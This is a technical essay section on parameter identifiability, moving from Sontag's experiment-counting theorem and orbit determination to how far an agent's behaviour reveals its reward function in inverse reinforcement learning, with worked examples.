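These counts depend on the geometry of orbits. Sontag's theorem, that $2r+1$ random experiments are enough for an analytic model with $r$ unknowns, applies far more widely.

Let $x$ be the list of unknowns, $\lambda$ the settings of an experiment (such as the time of a measurement), and $\beta(x,\lambda)$ the number the experiment returns. Two values $x_1$ and $x_2$ are distinguishable if $\beta(x_1,\lambda)$ and $\beta(x_2,\lambda)$ differ for at least one value of $\lambda$. Except for a negligible set of choices, any $2r+1$ values of $\lambda$ are enough to tell apart all distinguishable pairs at once, and the experimenter doesn't have to know beforehand which pairs those are.

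Random settings work because an analytic function of one variable that is zero along any interval, however short, is zero everywhere. Applied to the difference $\beta(x_1,\lambda) - \beta(x_2,\lambda)$, this means that if any setting $\lambda$ separates $x_1$ from $x_2$, almost every setting does.

One random experiment would therefore be enough to separate a single pair, but there are infinitely many pairs. With one unknown, the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ fill a plane. The first experiment typically fails to separate the pairs along certain curves in that plane. A second leaves only isolated points on those curves, and a third removes the points. With $r$ unknowns, the pairs fill a space of $2r$ dimensions. Each experiment lowers the dimension of the set of unseparated pairs by one, so it takes $2r+1$ experiments to separate them all.

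Only $r$ experiments are needed if the competing values are all close together, at least around typical values of the unknowns. If the $r$ results respond to the unknowns in independent ways, any small change in the unknowns alters at least one result. This gives only local identifiability, because distant values can still agree on all $r$ results.

Sontag also proves that no smaller number than $2r+1$ would work for every system. His example for $r = 1$ has a positive unknown $a$ and an experiment that returns

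$$\cos a + \lambda \sin a + \lambda^2 e^{a} \sin 2a .$$

This is a quadratic in $\lambda$, so three settings determine its three coefficients. Two settings are never enough, because whichever two the experimenter picks, there are two values of $a$ that give the same results at both and different results elsewhere.

The theorem fails for functions that are merely smooth, meaning they can be differentiated any number of times. Suppose an experiment with setting $u$ returns zero when the unknown $x$ is at least $u$, and a nonzero value when $x$ is below $u$. A smooth function can do this because it can be exactly zero over one range and nonzero outside it. Any two values of $x$ can be distinguished by a setting halfway between them, which gives zero for the larger value and not for the smaller. But any finite list of experiments has a largest setting. If that setting is 100, then $x = 101$ and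 $x = 102$ both give zero in every experiment, so no finite list can distinguish every pair.

For six orbital elements, the theorem guarantees that thirteen experiments are enough, whereas Gauss used three sightings. Part of the gap arises because a sighting gives two numbers and the theorem counts only one per experiment. Sontag suggests that $2r/p + 1$ experiments might be enough when each returns $p$ independent numbers, which would make seven sightings, but he had no satisfactory condition for when this holds in systems of differential equations. The rest of the gap comes from the difference between local and global identification, since three sightings sometimes fit a second orbit as well. Thirteen covers the worst case, and many systems need fewer. For a given model, *Computing all identifiable functions of parameters for ODE models* (2020) derives a bound on the number of experiments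 that is generally tight.

Checking a proposed answer takes fewer experiments than finding one. To distinguish one specified value of the $r$ unknowns from all the others, $r+1$ random experiments are enough, or seven for six unknowns, because one value in each pair being compared is fixed. By analogy, testing whether an agent has the reward function its developer intended may take fewer observations than inferring an unknown reward function.

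The analogy needs an agent whose action probabilities follow an analytic formula, which rules out the warehouse robot that always acts optimally.

### When the experimenter can intervene

A random choice of experiments separates only what some available experiment can separate. Sontag's main example is a model of a cell that makes an enzyme. Let $M$ be the amount of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the instructions for the enzyme, and let $E$ be the amount of enzyme. The model is

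$$\dot M = \frac{E^m}{1+E^m} - aM, \qquad \dot E = M - bE,$$

where a dot denotes a rate of change. The RNA breaks down at rate $a$ and the enzyme at rate $b$, and the exponent $m$ controls how strongly RNA production responds to the enzyme. With the two starting amounts, $M_0$ and $E_0$, that makes five unknowns. The experimenter can measure only the RNA, at times of their choosing. By the theorem, eleven measurements at random times separate any two sets of values that produce different RNA histories.

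Some sets produce the same history. Take $M_0 = 1$, $E_0 = 1$, $m = 2$, $a = 1/2$ and $b = 1$. Production and breakdown then balance exactly for both substances, and the RNA stays at 1 forever. It also stays at 1 with $M_0 = 1$, $E_0 = 2$, $m = 2$, $a = 4/5$ and $b = 1/2$. In general, for any positive $k$ and $\ell$, the values

$$M_0 = 1,\quad E_0 = k,\quad m = \ell,\quad a = \frac{k^\ell}{1+k^\ell},\quad b = \frac{1}{k}$$

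give a constant reading of 1. Eleven measurements can't separate the members of this family, and neither can eleven thousand.

Now let the experimenter add a substance that binds to the enzyme and neutralises it. At concentration $u$, the second equation becomes $\dot E = M - bE - uE$. Sontag shows that every pair of different values is now distinguishable, and his argument recovers the unknowns one after another:

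1. The RNA reading at the start gives $M_0$. At very high concentrations almost no enzyme survives, so RNA production stops and the RNA simply decays. After one unit of time the reading approaches $M_0 e^{-a}$, which gives $a$.
2. With $a$ known, the RNA record gives the production term $\dot M + aM$ at every moment, and from that the value of $E^m$.
3. At high concentrations, $E^m$ initially shrinks at a relative rate close to $mu$. Since the experimenter chose $u$, this gives $m$, and then $E$ itself, including $E_0$.
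4. With no added substance, the equation $\dot E = M - bE$ gives $b$.

The two sets of values that looked identical before can now be told apart at the first step. At high concentrations, the RNA level falls towards 0.61 with one set and 0.45 with the other. Eleven experiments with random concentrations and durations are again enough, provided the measurements are exact and every experiment starts from the same state. Restoring that state is hard with living cells but usually easy with software. Changing an agent's environment corresponds to adding the substance here.

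### Unknown numbers and unknown laws

Sontag's experimenter knows the form of the equations and lacks only five numbers. If the form is also unknown, the unknown is an entire function, which in general takes infinitely many numbers to describe. Perfect data can sometimes determine even that. One example in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) leads to the equation

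$$\ddot x = (1-d)\,f(x) - \bigl(d + f'(x)\bigr)\,\dot x ,$$

where the observer sees $x$ but knows neither the number $d$ nor the function $f$. If the graph of $f$ is curved and $d$ is not 1, a complete record of how $x$ moves, at every value and speed, determines both. If the graph is a straight line, it may not. For instance, $f(x) = 2x$ with $d = 4$ and $f(x) = 3x$ with $d = 3$ both give $\ddot x = -6x - 6\dot x$.

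Real records are finite, so the observer has to limit the candidates in advance. *Local identifiability of a parameter function in a system of differential equations* (Shalgin, 2025) gives conditions under which observations at finitely many points identify an unknown function locally. The dimension argument rules out any such result for a family of functions with more free parameters than the observations supply numbers.

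*That Alien Message*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), makes a bold claim about how far intelligence could make up for missing data. It says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Yudkowsky added that this was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but that the superintelligence would be directly considering it. The claim comes at the end of a story in which a human civilisation full of Einsteins works out alien physics from a few images that arrive ten years apart. The humans in the story stand for a fast AI system, and the slow, rather dim aliens stand for us.

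Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can infer, but he thinks the limit is very high. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so $n$ bits could in principle pick one hypothesis out of $2^n$ equally likely ones. Each image in his story contains about 4.2 million bits, far more than it takes to write down a law of physics. An angle measured to 5 arcseconds carries about 18 bits, so Gauss's three sightings, with two angles each, carried only about a hundred.

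Those hundred bits, though, were correlated with the quantity being inferred. Yudkowsky himself notes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with, and most of the objections to his claim amount to saying that a video of an apple contains very little information about the law of gravity.

Suppose we track only the apple's height, and three frames a tenth of a second apart show it 0, 4.9 and 19.6 cm below its starting point. If the acceleration is constant, the three frames determine the three unknowns (height, speed and acceleration at the start), giving an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared. But any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so these frames can't test whether the acceleration is constant. A fourth frame could, because constant acceleration predicts that the apple will be 44.1 cm down.

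Even a perfect demonstration of constant acceleration would reveal little about its cause. The computational physicist who writes as titotal argued this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture. The visible objects even seem to be evidence against it, because two apples falling side by side do not noticeably approach each other. Their attraction is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons.

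titotal adds that the video contains no usable information about how gravity changes with distance. The numbers bear this out. An apple that falls one metre gets closer to the Earth's centre by about one part in 6.4 million. Its acceleration rises on the way down by about 0.00003% under an inverse-square law and 0.00005% under an inverse-cube law. No webcam could tell these apart. This is the short-arc problem in an extreme form, and a higher frame rate would not help much.

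Defenders of the claim reply that a frame shows much more than a falling object. Shadows and reflections carry information about light, and the existence of apples, grass and a camera rules out any physics too simple to produce them. Defenders also dispute that Newton's theory is the natural default, since Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same fall and a mind used to curved geometry might find Einstein's equations just as simple. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three-dimensional space, because a fixed amount of influence spreading out from a point thins with the square of the distance.

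titotal had anticipated part of this reply. The post shows one picture of an apple and one of grass, and then reveals that both are computer-generated, by software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. Pictures of apples therefore don't require the physics of real apples. A defender can answer that somebody in a physical universe had to write the software, which is true, but that is a much weaker clue than an observation of gravity.

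Much of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish fitting the unknown numbers in a known law, listing a law as a hypothesis, and establishing that law against its rivals. Taken literally, Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would list general relativity as a hypothesis. That is plausible, but it hardly depends on the frames of the apple, since a sufficiently inventive mathematician could list the theory before seeing any of them. titotal interprets the claim as one about probability, which would require the frames to give the theory substantial support. On that reading, titotal has the better case, because data that two laws predict equally well cannot favour one of them, however clever the observer is. Any preference has to come from what the observer believed beforehand.

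When a planet strays from its predicted path, it can be hard to tell whether the law is wrong or only the numbers used with it. By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law, added an unseen planet with its own unknown orbit, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the perihelion of Mercury was drifting by 38 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law could explain, and he again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the Sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein accounted for the drift by replacing Newton's law.

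## An agent that always chooses the best action

The behavioural model plays the same role in IRL as Newton's law does in orbit determination. The oldest such model in IRL is that the agent always chooses the best action. Suppose this is true, and that the observer knows the environment and the discount factor exactly, as well as what the agent does in every state. The only unknown is then the reward function, which here assigns one number to each state.

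### The Ng–Russell condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. With $n$ states, the rewards form a column $R$ of $n$ numbers. For each action $a$, the table $P_a$ has one row per state, giving the probabilities of the next state if the agent takes $a$ there. $P_\pi$ is the same kind of table for the observed policy $\pi$, with each row based on the action the agent takes in that state.

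The value $V$ of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged. The inverse equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, whose terms account for the reward now, one step later, two steps later and so on.

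Now let the agent take some other action $a$ once and then return to its policy. Its reward now is the same, but from the next step it can expect $P_a V$ instead of $P_\pi V$. If the policy is optimal, no such detour pays, so $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ in every state. The converse also holds. If no single detour pays, a plan with several detours can't pay either, because the agent loses nothing by dropping the last one, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. (Discounting makes detours in the far future negligible.) Substituting for $V$ gives the condition:

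$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a .$$

The observer knows everything on the left except $R$, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. With $k$ actions there are $n(k-1)$ of these inequalities, because the agent's own action gives only $0 \ge 0$. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) uses this count.

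With three or more actions, there are more inequalities than unknown rewards, but the compatible rewards still typically fill a region. Each independent equation in orbit determination removes one dimension from the set of candidate orbits, whereas an inequality usually cuts away part of a set without reducing its dimension. The region always includes $R = 0$, which satisfies every inequality.

The region is larger still if rewards can depend on actions as well as states. An observer can then reproduce any policy with a reward of 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for every other action, which amounts to assuming that the agent wants to do whatever it does. Cao and colleagues point out this kind of solution.

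### Three states

Suppose an agent can move from any of three states to any other, or stay where it is, and it always goes to state 3. The values are then

$$V_3 = R_3 + \gamma V_3, \qquad V_1 = R_1 + \gamma V_3, \qquad V_2 = R_2 + \gamma V_3 .$$

Subtracting gives $V_3 - V_1 = R_3 - R_1$ and $V_3 - V_2 = R_3 - R_2$. The discount factor drops out, and the six inequalities reduce to two:

$$R_3 \ge R_1, \qquad R_3 \ge R_2 .$$

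State 3 is worth at least as much to the agent as either of the other states, but the agent's behaviour doesn't show how state 1 compares with state 2. Rewards of $(0.9, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 0.9, 1)$ fit that behaviour equally well. If someone closed off state 3, an agent with the first set of rewards would go to state 1, and an agent with the second would go to state 2.

Watching the agent for longer reveals nothing more about its reward function. A single move from state 1 to state 3 shows that both inequalities hold, because the agent could have stayed or gone to state 2, and all three states offer the same choices afterwards. Unless there is a tie, an observer who has seen that move can predict every later one while the environment stays the same.

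### When no ordinary reward fits

The agent in this example has three possible moves in each of three states, so it could have had any of 27 policies. Komanduru and Honorio divide policies into three classes according to the geometry of the inequalities, and all three classes occur here.

| Destinations the policy uses | Number of policies | Compatible rewards, apart from constant ones |
|---|---|---|
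| One | 3 | Any in which that state is at least as good as the others |
| Two | 18 | Only those in which the two destinations tie for best |
| Three | 6 | None |

If an agent stays in state 1 when it starts there, and stays in state 2 when it starts there, its behaviour implies both $R_1 \ge R_2$ and $R_2 \ge R_1$, so $R_1 = R_2$. Behaviour can therefore give equations even in this setting, but only where the agent is exactly indifferent, and rewards picked at random are almost never equal.

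Komanduru and Honorio conclude that no nonzero reward fits the class in the last row. That isn't quite right, because a reward of 5 in every state makes every policy optimal, just as zero does. They need to exclude all constant rewards. If they do, an agent that moves from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1 refutes the assumption that it acts optimally, much as a fourth sighting can refute an orbit. If constant rewards are allowed, no policy can refute that assumption, so finding a compatible reward is poor evidence that an agent is maximising anything.

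If the observer has to estimate the environment's transition probabilities from samples, the estimates will contain errors. In the tied cases, even the smallest error can make the inequalities inconsistent or turn the tie into a strict preference, so no finite number of samples makes the answer reliable. When the policy is strictly best for some reward, on the order of $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$ samples are enough, where $\beta$ measures how clearly the agent's actions can beat the alternatives. But this guarantees only that the inferred reward makes the observed policy optimal, and that reward may still be very different from the agent's own.

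### How many bits a policy can carry

There is a simple limit on what any policy of this kind can reveal. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $k^n$ deterministic policies, so learning which one the agent has conveys at most

$$\log_2 k^n = n \log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

on average. For the three-state agent that is about 4.75 bits. Rewards, on the other hand, form a continuum. Even if each reward could take only 1,000 different values, there would be a billion reward functions, and at least one of the 27 policies would have to be optimal for 37 million of them.

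The three-state policy carries much less than 4.75 bits. Leaving ties aside, the agent must go to its favourite state from every state, so only three policies are possible. If each state was equally likely to be the favourite, the policy carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Ranking all three states would take $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits, and the bit missing from the policy is whether state 1 is better than state 2.

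Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the reward function and wants to learn about the environment. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy conveys exactly $n \log_2 k$ bits about them for any non-constant reward function. It reaches this maximum because each of the $k^n$ policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. When the reward function is the unknown, the policies need not be optimal for equal shares of reward functions. In the three-state environment, 24 of the 27 policies are never optimal without tying with another policy.

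A policy in a larger environment can provide more bits in total, but still only a few for each unknown reward. A grid of 100 squares with five actions allows up to about 232 bits, more than twice what Gauss had in his three sightings. That is at most 2.3 bits for each of the grid's 100 unknown rewards, whereas Gauss had about 18 bits for each of his six unknowns. An astronomer can also get more bits from the same sighting with a better instrument, but an observer who already knows the whole policy has nothing left to measure more precisely.

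### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't

Some of the ambiguity is harmless because it does not affect behaviour in any environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates this ambiguity of representation from ambiguity that a different experiment could remove.

Adding a constant $c$ to every state's reward raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the differences between states stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number scales those differences without changing their sign. Neither operation affects what an optimal agent does in any environment with the same states, so rewards of $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(0, \tfrac13, \tfrac23, 1)$ give it the same incentives. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. They prove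 that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when their rescaled forms are identical.

For the three-state agent, rescaling leaves $(x, 0, 1)$ and $(0, x, 1)$, where $x$ is any number from 0 to 1. The observer now has one unknown number instead of three, but also doesn't know which state is worst. The observer cannot infer either from the policy, and this ambiguity matters because it affects what the agent would do if state 3 were unavailable.

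Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze. An agent takes a shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps another square $y$ carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to $x$. Both explanations fit the whole policy, and the observer would need to see the agent in a maze with different walls to tell which is right.

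Amin and Singh treat constant rewards as part of the ambiguity of representation, though for a different reason. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may do anything, so no experiment can rule out indifference. For the same reason, no method can be guaranteed to recognise every indifferent agent, since one might behave exactly like an agent with a real preference. Amin and Singh require a method to find the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

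If we assume only that an agent always takes a best action, it could go to state 3 a thousand times in a row and still be indifferent. It is sensible to infer from the repetition that the agent is not indifferent, but that requires a further assumption about how indifferent agents choose, such as at random each time.

When part of the reward is known, the scale of the hidden part affects which action is best. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a driver who has a hidden reward for behaviour such as courtesy to pedestrians and a known reward for a task such as parking. Doubling the hidden reward changes how the driver trades courtesy against parking, so only the added constant remains undetermined. The observer can measure the hidden reward against the known one, as Gauss measured distances against the Earth's orbit.

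### Choosing one reward from the region

Many applications need a single reward function, so IRL methods often add a rule for picking one. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best in each state, and subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards. For the three-state agent, with rewards between $-1$ and $1$, the rule gives $(-1, -1, 1)$ when $\lambda$ is below 1.5, $(0, 0, 1)$ when $\lambda$ is between 1.5 and 3, and zero everywhere when $\lambda$ is above 3. In each case, states 1 and 2 have equal rewards only because of the rule.

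Amin and Singh tested this rule on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 random mazes, one at a time, with a range of penalties. Even the best combination of maze and penalty misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. Guessing 5 for every square, without looking at the behaviour, would never have been off by more than 5. The measure is strict because it counts only the worst error, but the result shows that a selection rule can do little to make up for information missing from the behaviour.

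Fixing the scale of the rewards doesn't remove the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which rules out a reward of zero for everything. An equal reward for everything still satisfies all the constraints, so a solver may return it.

The paper's main idea, which is more promising, is to add demonstrations from agents that pursue the same reward less well, along with an upper limit on how far each one falls short. Suppose a second agent stays in state 2 forever, the discount factor is 0.9, and the observer knows that the agent's discounted average reward is at most 0.09 below the best possible. Staying earns an average of $R_2$, while moving to state 3 would earn $0.1R_2 + 0.9R_3$. The difference, $0.9(R_3 - R_2)$, can be at most 0.09, so $R_2$ is at most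 0.1 below $R_3$. The observer could not have learned this from the perfect agent's behaviour. However, the observer has to learn the limit of 0.09 from somewhere other than the behaviour.

### Kalman's controllers

Much of the difficulty so far arises because the agent has only a few separate actions, so small changes in its reward usually leave its behaviour unchanged. Kalman's problem of recovering a quadratic cost function is different because the actions are continuous, with the controller responding in proportion to the system's state.

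Take a cart on a frictionless track, at distance $x$ from its target and moving with velocity $v$. A controller accelerates it by $u = -k_1 x - k_2 v$, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are two positive numbers that an observer can measure. Suppose the controller minimises the total over time of

$$q_1 x^2 + 2 q_{12}\, x v + q_2 v^2 + u^2 .$$

The coefficient of $u^2$ is 1 because multiplying the whole cost by a positive number changes nothing. Solving the control problem gives

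$$q_1 = k_1^2, \qquad q_2 = k_2^2 - 2k_1 .$$

These are equations, like the astronomer's, so they determine $q_1$ and $q_2$ exactly. If $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 2$, then $q_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = 2$. The third coefficient, $q_{12}$, does not appear because $2xv$ is the rate at which $x^2$ changes. Its total depends only on where the cart starts and ends, so it is the same for every controller that brings the cart to rest at the target. The dimension argument therefore applies in full, since there are two measured numbers and three unknowns.

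Kalman also showed that some stable controllers don't minimise any cost of this kind. With $k_1 = k_2 = 1$, the cart settles at its target, but $q_2$ would have to be $-1$, which would reward speed instead of penalising it. For linear systems with a single control, he found that a stable controller is optimal exactly when its return difference, a measure of how feedback alters the system's response, is at least 1 at every frequency. For the cart, this condition is $k_2^2 \ge 2k_1$.

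An observer can therefore test whether a controller is optimal in Kalman's sense, but only if the family of costs is narrow. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) allowed the cost to include products of the state and the control, such as $xu$. Every linear controller of this kind, including the one that failed Kalman's test, then minimises some quadratic cost.

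## An agent that usually chooses the better action

Kalman's observer gets equations because a controller's response changes continuously with its cost function. An observer can also get equations from an agent with only a few separate actions, provided that the agent sometimes makes mistakes and makes them less often when they would lose more reward.

The usual model of such an agent is the *softmax agent*. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the worth of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning its immediate reward $f(s,a)$ plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The agent takes each action with probability

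$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}} .$$

The positive number $\lambda$, called the *temperature*, determines how strongly the agent favours better actions. The agent takes an action that is better by $\lambda$ about 2.7 times as often as the alternative, and one that is better by $3\lambda$ about 20 times as often. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when $\lambda$ is very large, it chooses almost at random. Cao and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the agent maximises its discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

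For any two actions, the rule gives

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} .$$

If an agent that never errs takes $a$, an observer learns only that $a$ is at least as good as $b$. If a softmax agent takes $a$ four times as often as $b$, the observer learns that $a$ is better by $\lambda \ln 4$, or about $1.386\lambda$. The softmax agent's action probabilities change continuously with the rewards, so the dimension argument that explains why two sightings can't determine an orbit now applies to reward functions.

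### Every reward that fits

For a softmax agent, the value of a state (including the entropy bonus) is $v(s) = \lambda \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. Putting this into the rule for $\pi$ gives $\lambda \ln \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - v(s)$. Since $Q(s,a)$ is $f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over where the action may lead, the reward must be

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] .$$

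The observer knows the policy, the environment, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, but not $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy contains no information about $v$. Whatever numbers $v$ assigns to the states, the formula gives a reward $f$ for which an agent will follow exactly the observed policy.

With $f$ chosen this way, $f(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ equals $v(s) + \lambda \ln \pi(a|s)$. Because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, $v$ then satisfies the equation that defines the agent's value function. This equation has no other solution. It implies that the most by which the agent's true values exceed $v$ is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it can't be positive. The same reasoning shows that no true value can fall below $v$, so the two are equal.

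Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy consists of $nk$ probabilities, but they sum to 1 in each state, so only $n(k-1)$ are independent. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one for each state.

With two sightings of a planet, Gauss could guess any two distances and get an orbit that reproduced both sightings. Similarly, an observer of the agent can guess a value for each state and get a reward function that reproduces the whole policy. A third sighting gives the astronomer two new numbers, so he no longer has to guess, but watching the agent for longer only gives more precise estimates of the same $n(k-1)$ numbers.

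One of the free numbers is harmless, because raising every $v(s)$ by the same amount only adds a constant to every reward. If the observer doesn't know $\lambda$, there is one more free number, since doubling $\lambda$, $v$ and $f$ together leaves the policy unchanged. The problem is easier than Gauss's in one respect, because the formula gives a single reward function once $v$ is known, whereas three sightings of a planet sometimes fit two orbits.

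The theorem also means that no policy can refute the model, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. For any such policy, there is a reward function that would give a softmax agent the same action probabilities.

### Two rewards, one policy

Suppose an agent has two states and two actions, stay and switch, which always have their intended effect. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent switches with probability 0.8 in state 1 and stays with probability 0.8 in state 2. These two independent probabilities constrain four unknown rewards, so two numbers remain free. Choosing $v = (0, 0)$ gives reward A, and choosing $v = (10, 0)$ gives reward B.

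| State and action | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| 1, switch | 0.8 | −0.22 | 9.78 |
| 2, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 2, switch | 0.2 | −1.61 | −10.61 |

Under reward A, the agent mildly prefers some actions to others and is indifferent between states. Under reward B, it receives a large reward for leaving state 1 and a large penalty for going back. Both rewards produce exactly the same policy. In state 1, for instance, reward B makes switching worth $9.78 + 0.9 \times 0 = 9.78$ and staying worth $-0.61 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8.39$. The difference is 1.39, the same as under reward A.

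Reward A is the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it to represent all the compatible rewards. This choice is convenient because computing Reward A requires no knowledge of the environment, but it assumes that the agent gives no weight to future rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make the same assumption.

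The difference between the two rewards is an example of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give each state a number, its potential. On every step the agent receives the potential of the state it is in and pays back the discounted potential of the state it enters next. Along any path the payments cancel in pairs:

$$\bigl(v(s_0) - \gamma v(s_1)\bigr) + \gamma\bigl(v(s_1) - \gamma v(s_2)\bigr) + \dots = v(s_0) .$$

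Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent can't change where it starts. Ng and his colleagues wanted to give learning agents hints without changing the best policy. For someone trying to infer the reward, the same cancellation means that $n$ numbers can't be recovered from the agent's behaviour.

### Assumptions about the form of the reward

The observer can close the gap by assuming that the reward function has fewer than $nk$ free numbers. The simplest assumption, that the reward depends only on the state, leaves $n$ unknowns, or $n-1$ ignoring the harmless constant. With two or more actions, there are then at least as many probabilities, $n(k-1)$, as unknowns.

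In the two-state example, staying and switching in state 1 now earn the same reward, so the agent's preference for switching must come from the difference in future value. That requires $0.9\,(v(2) - v(1)) = \ln 4$, so the value of state 2 is 1.54 higher than that of state 1. The formula for $f$ then gives state 2 a reward that is also 1.54 higher. A and B are both ruled out because they give different rewards for different actions in the same state.

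The agent's choices in state 2 give a second equation for the same unknown, which serves the same purpose as Gauss's fourth sighting. This equation also gives a difference of 1.54, so the assumption passes a test. If the agent had stayed in state 2 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the equation would have given 0.94, and no reward depending on the state alone would have fitted.

Having enough values doesn't guarantee a unique answer here either. For example, if a robot alternates between day states and night states, adding a number $c$ to the reward of every day state and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every night state leaves its policy unchanged, because each bonus cancels the next penalty after discounting. The robot never has to choose between a day state and a night state, so an observer can't infer from its choices how it compares the two. Cao and colleagues call two states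 linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. When moves have deterministic outcomes, the observer can identify a state-only reward, up to a constant, exactly when a chain of such links connects all the states. When outcomes are random, the same condition works if the actions vary enough in where they lead.

A deadline can help an observer infer the reward even if it depends on the action as well as the state. Suppose the two-state agent starts in state 1 and has exactly two moves. On the last move it has no future to consider, so its action probabilities in each state give the difference between the rewards for the two actions there. The probabilities on the first move then give the difference in value between being in state 1 and being in state 2 with one move left, which relates the rewards in one state to those in the other. Together these three differences determine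 the four rewards up to an added constant. The last move alone distinguishes rewards A and B in the table, because in state 1 the agent would switch with probability 0.8 under A and 0.99997 under B.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) proves that an observer can recover a softmax agent's reward up to a constant if the agent has a deadline and the runs are long enough. This holds in environments where each move has only one possible outcome and the agent can reach any place from any other, unless some whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. The day-and-night robot is an exception because all its loops have even length. Letting the agent stay put in even one place removes the exception. The paper suggests that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should design the maze so that the mouse can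 stand still.

The method assumes that the observer knows the deadline and that the reward for each action stays the same as the deadline approaches. It can also fail when outcomes are random. If every action leads to a random state with equal probabilities, a reward that depends only on the state has no effect on behaviour.

The observer can also supply the $n$ missing numbers by fixing the reward of one action in every state, for example by assuming that doing nothing has a reward of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) compares its approach, which also recovers a normalised reward, with earlier work of this kind. The answer depends heavily on which action the observer fixes. If the reward for staying is zero in both states of the example, the reward for switching from state 1 is 13.9. If the reward for switching is zero instead, the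 rewards for staying are −0.73 and 0.73. The observer can't use the policy to choose between these assumptions, since both results reproduce it perfectly.

### Rewards written as short programs

Another way to narrow the search is to look for a reward that a short computer program can express. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model, which reads examples of expert and random behaviour and writes Python functions that take a state and return a reward. An evolutionary search keeps the functions that best separate expert states from the others, and the model revises them using the cases they got wrong. In some experiments, an agent then trains on the best function, and its behaviour provides new negative examples.

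GRACE inferred reward functions from eight expert runs per task on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with doors, keys and balls. These functions ranked expert states above the others in held-out data. New agents trained on the inferred rewards succeeded every time on a task that involves opening two doors. Agents trained with GAIL, an older method that uses a neural network to judge how expert-like behaviour is, succeeded 37% of the time, even though GAIL had 2,000 expert runs per task. GRACE did less well where a state is a long list of numbers. On a simulated walking humanoid, it scored about 5,900 at best, against 6,521 for GAIL with 200 expert runs.

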